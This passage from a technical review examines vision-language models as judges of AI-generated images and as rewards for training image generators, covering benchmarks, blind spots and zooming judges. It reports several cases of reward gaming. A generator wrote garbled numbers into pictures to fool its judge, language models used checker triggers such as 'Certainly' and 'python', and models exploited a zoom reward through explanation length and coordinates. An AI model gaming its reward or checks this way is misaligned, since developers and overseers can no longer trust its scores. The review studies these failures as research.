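Newer OpenAI models did improve at a related task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on whether they could tell if each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. GPT-5.5 caught 104 of the 132 generated portraits and wrongly called 3 of the 66 photographs AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 115 and misjudged only one photograph. Its sensitivity (d′) was 3.13, compared with 2.42 for GPT-5.5 and 2.33 for people in their twenties.

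The newer models still varied widely in their thresholds for calling an image AI-generated. Claude Fable 5 had the highest d′, 3.41, and identified every generated portrait, but it also called 22.7% of the photographs AI-generated. The criterion c, which measures the threshold, ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 87% of all images AI-generated, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which called nearly everything real. People of all ages had a c close to zero. A model can therefore be better than people at telling the images apart and still make one kind of mistake far too often.

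Single runs can also exaggerate progress. Kim and colleagues gave every model four labeled examples and repeated the test with different ones. On average, the models changed their answers at least once for about a quarter of the images, partly because of ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 89.0%. Averaged over five sets of examples, GPT-5.6 Sol still led GPT-5.5 by 92.1% to 84.4%, so its lead wasn't just due to a lucky choice of examples. But a judge may recognize a generated face from its skin texture or lighting, without finding a malformed part.

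### Which misses have shrunk?

The answer varies by defect in the newest available tests. These tests rarely include a model's predecessor, so the table shows how judges perform now but not always how they have changed.

| Kind of defect | State of the misses | Judges tested include |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong positions | Shrunk sharply | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 |
| Wrong counts and attributes | Shrunk | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
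| Extra or missing body parts | Persist in most judges; fewer in Gemini, with more false alarms | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fused or misshapen parts | Persist in cautious judges; mostly replaced by false alarms in Gemini | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Malformed objects | Persist in the older judges tested | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Deformed letters | Persist; partly replaced by false alarms in Gemini | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
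| Layout faults on phone screens | Persist, along with many false alarms | Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The progress on positions, counts and attributes is the most convincing, because it was measured by having the judge choose the correct image from a pair. Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't have improved on Gemini 3.5 Flash on that test just by reporting more mistakes.

A comparison with human experts also suggests that judges are now better at checking content than at spotting visible faults. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with multiple-choice questions about generated images, without showing them the prompts. On attributes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-5.2 87.3%, while the best overall human expert scored 74.5%. On counts, Gemini scored 92.0%, the expert 88.5% and GPT-5.2 76.9%, but on only about 26 questions. On visible generation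 faults, the expert scored 67.6%, Gemini 65.9%, GPT-5.2 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 52.0%.

Judges still tend to report what a picture was supposed to show. When an image didn't match its prompt and a model answered a question about it wrongly, the model chose the answer that fit the prompt 88.6% of the time, averaged over the 23 models. The models weren't given the prompts, so this may reflect a bias toward ordinary scenes. The figure overstates the tendency because over a third of the benchmark's questions are yes-or-no, and on a mismatched image the only wrong answer to such a question is the one that fits the prompt.

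A larger judge doesn't necessarily avoid these errors. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, the three judges that were too lenient toward wrong best-of-16 picks included a larger model from the original judge's family and a model from another family. Images that fool one judge can evidently fool others, even those that had no part in choosing them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher recall on body parts reflects both better discrimination and a lower threshold for reporting defects. On the yes-or-no questions about unusual numbers of fingers and legs in *CDH-Bench*, its d′, a measure of discrimination, is about 2.9, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5.4.

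In SalArt-VQA, Gemini answered all four questions correctly for 62.4% of the images with merged, disconnected or otherwise impossibly joined parts, but only 42.4% of those with a single warped or smeared part. For 148 of the 475 defective images, no model answered all four correctly, so combining the judges' answers wouldn't remove every blind spot.

Recall can be misleading when judges check for deformed characters. In Chen and colleagues' test of single Chinese characters, Gemini 3.7 Flash caught about nine times as many faulty ones as GPT-5.6 Sol, but their d′ values, which also account for false alarms, are about 1.1 and 0.8. Qwen3.8-Max caught far fewer than Gemini but has a slightly higher d′, about 1.2. Gemini's recall is high mainly because it flags far more characters, and all three judges are poor at telling faulty characters from correct ones.

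Gemini judges also penalize lettering that people accept. Yu and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, misread some text and was systematically too harsh on handwritten or rendered text. In one case, it mistook decorative letter-like marks on an object for an annotation and penalized them as gibberish. Using such a judge's scores as a reward could discourage harmless decoration without reliably removing deformed letters.

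In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on phone screens, where faults in lettering and layout resemble some of those in generated images. They made faulty pages by changing the underlying code, so they knew exactly which element was wrong. Judges had to draw a box around each fault and leave clean pages unmarked. The table shows how often two of the judges found general faults, such as overlapping elements or text running off the screen, and style faults, such as one square button among round ones.

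| Judge | General faults found (%) | Style faults found (%) | Clean real pages flagged (%) | Clean generated pages flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38 | 41 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45 | 32 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 62% of the clean real pages, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms on the real photographs in SalArt-VQA. These results don't show that Claude became more prone to false alarms between versions, because one test used screens and the other photographs, and the instructions also differed.

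The five leading models in the test found 47 to 72% of the faults in text layout. They caught nearly every word broken in the middle but few labels whose letters touched. They also flagged many pages for wide spacing that was consistent across all similar labels and therefore not a fault. One of the researchers rechecked 481 test items and found 85 labeling errors, but removing them changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01.

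The models answered nearly all of the written questions about good design correctly, but when a red box marked a fault on a screen, they named it in only 41 to 59 of 70 cases. They did even worse at finding unmarked faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated pages each have one general or style fault. At Gemini 4 Argon's rates, the judge would correctly locate about 40 of those faults and wrongly flag about 162 of the 900 clean pages.

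## What happens to unpunished defects when a generator is trained on the score?

When a generator is trained on a judge's scores, its pictures change in response to them, unlike the fixed set in a benchmark. The judge's blind spots can therefore affect what the generator draws. A defect that doesn't lower the reward may persist at about its old rate, or become more common if it tends to appear alongside something the judge scores highly. The generator may also replace a defect the judge detects with one it misses.

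The best evidence so far is that unpunished defects persist, and there are also clear examples of training changing the kind of defect. The evidence that training makes malformed parts more common is weak, because researchers have mostly measured realism or overall quality instead of counting defects.

### What the best-scoring generator looks like

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original version. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026), for example, combines GRPO with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p0(x) be the probability that the original generator makes image x, p(x) the probability that the trained one does, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

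average of r(x) − b × KL(p, p0), where KL(p, p0) = average of log(p(x) / p0(x))

Both averages are over images from the trained generator, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms combine into one:

−b × average of log(p(x) / [p0(x) exp(r(x)/b)])

Dividing the part in square brackets by a constant, so that it sums to 1 over all images, gives a probability distribution, p\*. The whole expression then equals a constant minus b × KL(p, p\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is

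p\*(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(r(x)/b)

Reward training reweights the images that the original generator could make. If an image with fused fingers and one with normal fingers get the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

Suppose a judge catches a share q of the defective images, with no pattern to which ones, and always gives the same image the same verdict. It raises no false alarms, and its penalty is so heavy that exp(r/b) is practically zero for any image it catches. All other images earn the same reward. The sound images and a share 1 − q of the defective ones then keep their full weight, so

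odds of a defect after training = (1 − q) × odds before training

If 30% of the original images are defective, the odds of a defect are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Burgess and colleagues measured recall of 13.5% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt and 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with their improved system. With these values for q, the first judge would leave 27.0% of images defective and the second 3.9%. The table shows how these results change with other assumptions.

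| Assumption | Defective after training, recall 13.5% | Defective after training, recall 90.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty, no false alarms | 27.0% | 3.9% |
| Mild penalty, equal to b | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Heavy penalty, with estimated false alarm rates of 7% and 61% | 28.5% | 9.4% |
| Heavy penalty, no false alarms, defective images share a rewarded trait | 37.9% | 6.2% |

False alarms also remove sound images. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of them, the odds are multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − f) instead of 1 − q.

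In the last row, the defective images also have a trait the judge rewards, such as a dramatic pose, which raises their reward by 0.5 × b. This multiplies their weight by exp(0.5), or 1.65, which more than cancels the effect of a judge that catches only 13.5% of them. Defects become more common than before training, even though the judge never rewards the defects themselves. For this judge, a trait that adds only 0.145 × b cancels the benefit of detection. For the judge with 90.6% recall, the trait would have to add about 2.4 × b.

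These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and some developers leave out the KL penalty.

A starting rate of 30% may also be too low. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people marked the defects in 30,096 images from four recent generators, and about 75% of the images had at least one. Starting from that rate, the two judges in the first row would leave about 72% and 22% of images defective.

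The formula also implies that the judge's own scores can't reveal the problem. In the first row, the judge misses every defective image that remains. Its recall on the trained generator's images is therefore zero, and its scores would indicate that the generator no longer makes mistakes.

### Why a pattern of misses is worse than random misses

The calculation assumes that the judge misses the same images every time. If it instead detected each defect independently with a probability of 13.5% each time it scored an image, every defective image would have a lower average reward. A penalty of 20 × b would reduce that average by 0.135 × 20 × b, or 2.7 × b, and multiply the odds of a defect by exp(−2.7), or 0.067. The share of defective images would fall from 30% to 2.8%, compared with 27.0% for the judge with fixed misses, although both have the same recall.

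Random misses mainly slow training down, because the judge still penalizes every kind of defect, only less often. But if a judge consistently penalizes six fingers and never penalizes fused ones, training the generator for longer won't make the judge penalize fused fingers.

Fixed misses that follow no pattern probably do less harm than the formula suggests. A generator can't easily learn an arbitrary list of pictures that the judge overlooks, although it can learn a consistent blind spot much more easily. A penalty for one malformed hand also discourages similar hands, including those the judge would overlook.

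The best controlled evidence on this comes from language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately built errors into the program that checked the answers. Passing a wrong answer corresponds to a judge missing a defect, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on training |
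|---|---|
| Passes wrong answers or rejects correct ones at random | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, until the model avoids the format |
| Passes answers that are close to correct | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

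The word "Certainly" did limited damage because the model could put it in front of ordinary arithmetic. To use "python," however, the model began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears before training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. The most dangerous triggers are common and accompany bad answers. If a trigger that accompanies bad answers is rare, it tends to disappear because the model learns to avoid bad answers before it learns to use the trigger.

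By analogy, a fault that appears in otherwise attractive images may limit how much a generator improves, while one that appears in bad images could make the generator worse. Besides the judge's overall recall, developers would therefore benefit from knowing which faults are common in the original generator's output and what usually appears with them.

A lower error rate in the checker doesn't guarantee better training. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, so that it passed only those that were too high or only those that were too low, training went worse than with the full range. The smaller range pushed the model in one direction. Vision-language models are similarly lopsided with body parts, overlooking missing ones more often than extra ones. A generator might therefore learn to drop fingers, though arithmetic alone can't show that it would.

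Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, mostly in text tasks, and also concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. For purely random errors, the training signal shrinks by a simple factor:

J = recall − false alarm rate

GPT-4o's recall is 13.5% and its estimated false alarm rate is 7%, so J, the difference between them, is about 0.07. Even if all its errors were random, training would get only about 7% of the signal a perfect judge would provide. If J is negative, training makes the generator worse. Misses may also do more harm than false alarms. In one experiment on writing code, models scored 14.6 when trained with a checker that erred mostly by passing wrong programs and 16.0 with one that erred mostly by rejecting correct ones, although J was 0.3 in both cases. With an error-free checker, the score was 20.8.

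A judge's recall can also fall as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Recall measured before training may therefore overstate the judge's recall on images the generator makes afterward.

### Ties remove the signal

GRPO gives a clean image and a damaged one in the same group the same advantage if their scores are equal. If every image in the group has the same score, the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero, and developers have to choose how to handle this case. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026), which trains a model to choose the order in which a generator fills in an image, sets the advantage to zero when scores are practically identical. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) removes such groups from training altogether, including from the KL penalty.

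Low recall makes ties much more common. Suppose a judge only reports whether an image has a defect and never raises a false alarm. It scores images in groups of four, from a generator that makes defects 30% of the time. A perfect judge would give all four images the same verdict in about 25% of groups, because they would all be sound or all be defective. With 13.5% recall, that figure rises to about 85%. The generator would then learn nothing about defects from most of the computation.

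Hong and colleagues show how real scorers differ in this respect. The table gives more of their results on the 202 pairs of clean and damaged images. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tied | Preferred the damaged image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
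| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

UnifiedReward and HPS both look weak, but for different reasons. UnifiedReward's main problem is that it often gave the two images the same score. When the scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. HPS always scored one image higher, but it chose the clean image only 53% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA favored the damaged images more often than chance would easily explain. Training a generator on either could make damage more common, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

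Images in a real group also differ in color and lighting. If the judge doesn't penalize a malformed hand, those differences determine which image training reinforces, as with the six-fingered balloon picture.

### Training on four rewards left malformed objects in place

Hong and colleagues also carried out the most direct study of what happens in training. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open image generator with 1 or 7 billion parameters, on four reward settings:

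- HPS, which predicts how much people will like an image
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present and in the right place
- HPS and GDino combined
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to check whether an image matches its prompt

Only ORM is a vision-language judge, so the study is about rewards more generally.

Training on a reward raised its own score and those of similar scorers, but often lowered others. Training the smaller generator on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered measures of object placement and agreement with the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM raised those measures but lowered scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. No setting trained on PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward, and those scores did not improve consistently. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier but smaller gains.

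The pictures changed according to the reward used in training. Training on HPS produced pictures with vivid colors, dramatic lighting and busy backgrounds, and these pictures were often oversaturated. Training on GDino and ORM produced simpler scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. The combined reward still led to oversaturated pictures.

Malformed objects appeared under every setting. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a shared blind spot because none of the rewards reliably penalizes damaged structure.

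The examples alone don't show that training caused these faults, because they compare generators trained on different rewards and include no pictures from the original Janus-Pro for the same prompts. The automatic scores do include the original model. The table shows faithfulness scores from EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model as its judge. Faithfulness measures how well an image's content matches reality.

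| Training reward | Faithfulness, 1B generator | Faithfulness, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| GDino | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.784 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.756 | 0.861 |

No setting changed faithfulness by more than 0.03, and the changes went in both directions. (The 7B results for GDino and for HPS with GDino are identical to four decimal places, which may be a copying error.) A separate scorer that Hong and colleagues built to detect damage also showed no meaningful improvement during training with any of the four rewards. Both results suggest that the defects persisted, though neither suggests that they became much more common.

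The clearest before-and-after count comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that most malformed Chinese characters remained after training with a reward that only reads text.

### A reward for undamaged images

To address the shared blind spot, Hong and colleagues added a reward called ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

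ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Hong and colleagues improved the model's instruction without retraining the model. They used about 200 labeled examples and started from a single sentence that asked whether there were any unrealistic artifacts. In each round, the method collected images the model had misjudged, analyzed the errors, wrote revised instructions, and kept the ones that best predicted the labels. Their example of a final instruction tells the model to look for irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles, but doesn't mention hands or limbs.

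ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and got 39 wrong, for an accuracy of 0.80. This may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say they kept the images used to improve the instruction separate from those used to test it. A short instruction can't memorize hundreds of images, so any overstatement is probably smaller than it would be for a retrained model, but only a test on new pairs could settle this.

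Much of ArtifactReward's advantage over UnifiedReward comes from having fewer ties. Among pairs without ties, ArtifactReward was right 80.5% of the time and UnifiedReward 78%. The pairs UnifiedReward tied on may have been harder, though, so this doesn't prove that the two detect damage equally well.

The next table shows how WISE scores changed when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each training setting. WISE is a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. T2I-R1 is an existing training method with its own combination of rewards.

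| Original reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| GDino | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

Realism rose in every setting, as did faithfulness on EvalAlign. For example, when the smaller generator was trained on HPS, realism went from 0.45 to 0.58 and faithfulness from 0.757 to 0.930. Aesthetic scores fell wherever the original reward had favored striking colors, which Hong and colleagues consider an acceptable tradeoff.

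No people judged realism in this comparison. WISE uses GPT-4o, which is a different model from the one that supplied the reward, but GPT-4o with a plain prompt misses most malformed bodies. It may have given higher scores mainly because the colors became more natural. Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to both less distortion and less saturation. The example pictures show fewer malformed objects after the change, but they don't show how often defects occurred.

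ArtifactReward presumably misses some defects too, since it preferred the damaged image in almost a fifth of the pairs. If the defects it misses follow a pattern, longer training could make them a growing share of those that remain. A generator trained with ArtifactReward therefore needs a different judge, or preferably people, to check its images.

### Does training make defects more common?

The realism scores somewhat support this idea. Before Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, training on HPS lowered the larger generator's realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and training on GDino lowered it to 0.517. But the other two settings raised it, and all four raised the smaller generator's realism above its original 0.355. Realism also depends on color and style, so a decrease doesn't necessarily mean more malformed parts.

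Zhang and colleagues found a larger decrease when a vision-language judge was the only reward. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps on UnifiedReward-2.0, a newer version of the scorer that tied on so many of the 202 pairs. The average probability that a picture was real, as estimated by a separate fake-image detector, fell from 0.211 to 0.149. The pictures also began to look more like illustrations or anime.

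When they added penalties from a defect detector, the average rose to 0.228. The detector draws a box around each defect and rates its importance from 1 to 100. The training method subtracts a penalty from the reward in the boxed area only:

reward at a location = UnifiedReward score − penalty for artifacts there − penalty for mismatches there

Training then compares each location across the eight images in a group, so two images with the same overall score can receive different rewards around a malformed hand. But the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's overall scores, so it shrinks when those scores are close together and disappears when they are identical.

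The fall from 0.211 to 0.149 shows that training on a judge can make pictures look less real, but it doesn't measure the number of defects, since a perfectly drawn cartoon would also look less like a photograph. The increase with the detector is similarly hard to interpret, because the penalties may have helped mainly by preventing a change of style.

Zhang and colleagues did count defects before and after in a different experiment, but it used an editing model to repair finished images and didn't train a generator. Editing with guidance from their detector reduced the number of defects by 37.55%, compared with 30.71% for editing with only the caption. The same detector guided the repairs and counted the defects, so defects it misses wouldn't appear in either figure.

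A better test would use the same prompts before and after training and have people mark defects without knowing which generator made each picture. It would count each kind of defect separately, because a fall in extra fingers could hide a rise in fused ones. It should also record features such as the number of people in each picture, because if training leads a generator to draw fewer people, malformed hands will become rarer even if it draws hands no better.

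### When a generator finds a different mistake

The oldest clear example of a defect changing in kind comes from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The generator was trained to draw a specified number of animals, with rewards from LLaVA, an early vision-language model. It learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas." LLaVA treated the lettering as evidence of the count, so a picture with the wrong number of animals and garbled text earned a high reward.

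LLaVA treated the new fault, garbled text, as evidence that the picture was right, so training rewarded the generator for producing it. A judge indifferent to lettering would have missed the defect without rewarding it. In terms of the formula, the lettering is a rewarded trait attached to a defective image.

The same trick appeared more recently without any training. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), a search method looked for images that a vision-language judge would score highly. For a prompt about an analog clock at exactly 4:45, it found an image with "4:45" written on the clock face and the hands in the wrong position. The judge was asked whether the clock was showing 4:45, and it apparently accepted the written time. A question about the positions of the two hands would be harder to satisfy with text.

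*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* recommends telling the judge explicitly which tricks to reject. This worked for a few tricks, but with four or more conditions the instruction became unreliable and the search got stuck on mediocre images. Running the judge several times for each image was more robust but required more computation.

Penalizing defects can cause the same kind of substitution. For example, the generator trained by Hu and colleagues covered text with plain blocks, which would have looked like an improvement if only deformed letters were counted. These cases show that substitution happens, but not how often.

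### How often would people need to step in?

If a judge has a stable blind spot, a developer could use a more reliable source of rewards for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this by alternating their faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker in one step out of ten overcame most of the harm in the runs where accuracy had stopped improving early. In the "python" run, where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it every second step.

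The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then passed everything, so its steps provided almost no signal, and most of the training signal came from the correct checker. An image generator might similarly keep the vivid colors that a judge rewards while learning to draw well-formed hands.

For images, people would probably be the more reliable source of labels. The arithmetic experiments ran for up to 500 steps with 256 answers each. In an image run of that size, people would have to label 12,800 images to check every tenth step, or 64,000 to check every second step. Zhang and colleagues' annotators took about 1,085 hours to mark defects in 30,096 images. At that speed, checking every tenth step would take about 460 hours of work, and checking every second step about 2,300. A simple verdict on each image would be quicker than drawing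 boxes, but training would still have to wait for people to finish each batch.

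## Does letting a judge zoom in or use tools help?

Zooming in and using tools both help judges catch some faults. A judge that misses a fused finger in a full picture might detect it in an enlarged crop, and one that miscounts bowls could use an object detector to count them. Zooming works best when the region to inspect is already known, and detectors can improve checks on the objects in a picture. There is little evidence that either helps a judge find a malformed part on its own, and much of the improvement credited to zooming comes from the training that goes with it.

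### A judge that takes a second look

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zoom-IQA*, built a judge that decides for itself whether to inspect part of an image. It rates general quality, such as blur, noise and exposure, and learned to do so from photographs, so it isn't a detector of six-fingered hands. Its procedure still shows how an inspecting judge works:

1. First impression: the model looks at the whole image, describes its flaws and gives a provisional rating.
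2. Choice of region: if the case seems easy, the model stops. If not, it gives the coordinates of a box around the part it is unsure about.
3. Crop: a program cuts that box out of the original image at full resolution.
4. Second look: the model receives the whole image, the crop and its own earlier explanation, and describes what the crop confirmed or revealed.
5. Final score: the model raises, lowers or keeps its rating.

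Given a night photograph of a statue, the model cropped in on the statue and its pedestal, found noise on the lit surfaces, and lowered its rating from 2.20 to 2.05.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 7,000 worked examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for rated photographs. One filter removed examples whose answers barely changed when Gemini no longer saw the image, since the text alone could have produced them. Another removed explanations that didn't fit known properties of the image, such as its sharpness. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving ratings close to people's and for ranking images correctly, but not for putting the box in the right place.

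The table compares the result with those of three judges that don't zoom. It gives each judge's correlation with human ratings on KonIQ, a set of photographs, and AGIQA, a set of generated images. The times are for a third set, on one H200 processor.

| Judge | Photographs | Generated images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeQA | 0.953 | 0.809 | 0.021 |
| Q-Insight | 0.918 | 0.816 | 0.047 |
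| VisualQuality-R1 | 0.910 | 0.817 | 0.046 |
| Zoom-IQA | 0.938 | 0.816 | 0.068 |

On photographs, Zoom-IQA beat the other two judges that explain their ratings, but it had no advantage over them on generated images. Its explanations improved more than its scores. Fifteen people ranked the three judges' explanations, and Zoom-IQA's average rank on KonIQ was 1.11, against 2.31 and 2.58 for the others.

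The choice of region matters, because always cropping the center lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.938 to 0.898. It's less clear how much cropping itself adds. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.836, and a version trained without the zoom procedure scored 0.834. Liang and colleagues don't report a version that had the same reinforcement learning but no crops.

The crops are also fairly loose, covering about 36% of the image on average. If a crop is encoded with as many visual tokens as the whole image was, a hand that covered 9 tokens will cover 25. That is an improvement, but Ge and colleagues found that small objects kept getting easier to identify at much higher magnifications.

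### Teaching a model where to crop

If the training data records where the relevant region is, developers can reward the model for covering it. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

reward = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + 0.1 × extra + 1.0 × missed)

Here "covered" is the part of the region inside the crop, "missed" is the part outside it, and "extra" is the rest of the crop. Missed area counts ten times as much as extra area. Suppose a malformed hand has an area of 100 units:

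| Crop | Covered | Extra | Missed | Reward with equal weights | Reward as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hand and its surroundings | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Exactly half the hand | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the model would learn to prefer the tight crop that cuts off half the fingers. Dong and colleagues train on cropping first, then on answering questions. When they rewarded both at once, models often reasoned only in words, without using the tools.

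Few image collections mark the relevant region. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, avoid the need for such labels by testing whether the model's explanation depends on what it cropped. When the model answers correctly after a crop, they assume the crop was a good one. They then swap in a different region, keep the model's explanation as it was, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it:

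reward = log(2 × P(explanation | chosen crop) / [P(explanation | chosen crop) + P(explanation | wrong crop)])

If the explanation is equally likely with the chosen crop and a wrong one, the reward is 0. If it is four times as likely with the chosen crop, the reward is log(1.6), or 0.47. In practice, the reward is calculated for each token, and the total is kept between −1 and 1. The wrong crops start out far from the chosen one and gradually overlap it more, which makes them harder to tell apart from it.

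Some models learned shortcuts. When all the wrong crops were easy to rule out, one model raised its reward by adjusting the length of its explanation and repeating its earlier words. Two others, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, used the coordinates in the text to tell the crops apart. Helm and Gurevych fixed this by keeping the text the same and changing only the picture.

A developer could in principle use this method to train a judge on images labeled only as sound or defective. But SalArt-VQA showed that judges often give the right verdict while pointing to the wrong fault. In those cases, the method would treat a bad crop as a good one.

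Developers also have to decide how strongly to encourage zooming. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) gives a correct answer 2.0 points if the model zoomed and 0.8 if it didn't, which encourages zooming even when it isn't needed. *ForensicZoom* (2026), which detects forged faces, makes zooming expensive:

| Outcome | Without zooming | After zooming |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Forgery missed | −2.0 | −1.0 |

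If zooming gives the model a 90% chance of catching a forgery, it should zoom whenever its chance without zooming is below about 78%. A judge of generated images could use a similar rule to zoom in only on doubtful cases.

### A loose crop beats a near miss

Helm and Gurevych also tested what makes a crop useful. They built grids of small photographs, each showing either a muffin or a chihuahua, which look alike from a distance, and asked models what was in a numbered cell. Because they knew where each cell was, they could measure the crops directly. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

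| Model | Correct answers (%) | Share of the cell inside the crop (%) | Share of the crop inside the cell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 73.4 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Mini-o3 | 77.1 | 64.6 | 45.1 |
| Trained with the contrastive reward | 85.6 | 86.8 | 33.9 |
| Trained with a fixed bonus for zooming and answering correctly | 88.5 | 90.4 | 33.8 |

Mini-o3 made the tightest crops but often missed part of the cell. Across the eight models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how much of the cell the crop covered and only 0.43 with how tightly it fit. Eight models are a small sample, but the result makes sense because a model can ignore some extra background but can't assess a finger outside the crop. A judge checking a hand should therefore include the wrist and some space around the fingertips in its crop.

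### How much does the crop itself contribute?

A model trained to zoom may improve because it zooms or because the training made it better at answering visual questions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 15,000 questions, with a crop tool available, and tested 21 successive versions of each with and without the tool. Most of the questions were about high-resolution images. At any point,

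improvement with the tool = improvement without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole of training and attributed 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL to the tool. Most of the progress therefore appeared even when the model couldn't zoom. When tested without the tool, models trained without it were nearly as accurate as models trained with it, at 64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL.

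Cropping can still help. Qwen3-VL had already learned to crop before its release, and its accuracy started at 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it. Further training improved its accuracy faster without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank. Qwen2.5-VL hadn't learned to crop before its release, and at first it did worse with the tool (42.2%) than without it (48.4%).

Ma and colleagues then divided the tool's effect into gains, where a wrong answer became right, and harms, where a right answer became wrong. Training mostly reduced the harms. It did little to help zooming correct the answers that the model still got wrong without it.

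To find out why, they examined 370 questions that the final Qwen2.5-VL got wrong with and without the tool. They classified all 99 cases in which it had zoomed and a random 100 of the 271 in which it hadn't. Scaling up that sample gives these estimates:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model should have zoomed but didn't | 222 |
| It didn't zoom, and it wasn't clear that it should have | 49 |
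| It cropped the wrong region | 52 |
| It cropped the right region and still misread clear evidence | 37 |
| It cropped the right region, but the detail was still too hard to make out | 10 |

In about three-quarters of these failures, the model never looked closely at the right part of the image. A sharper crop would have helped in very few of them.

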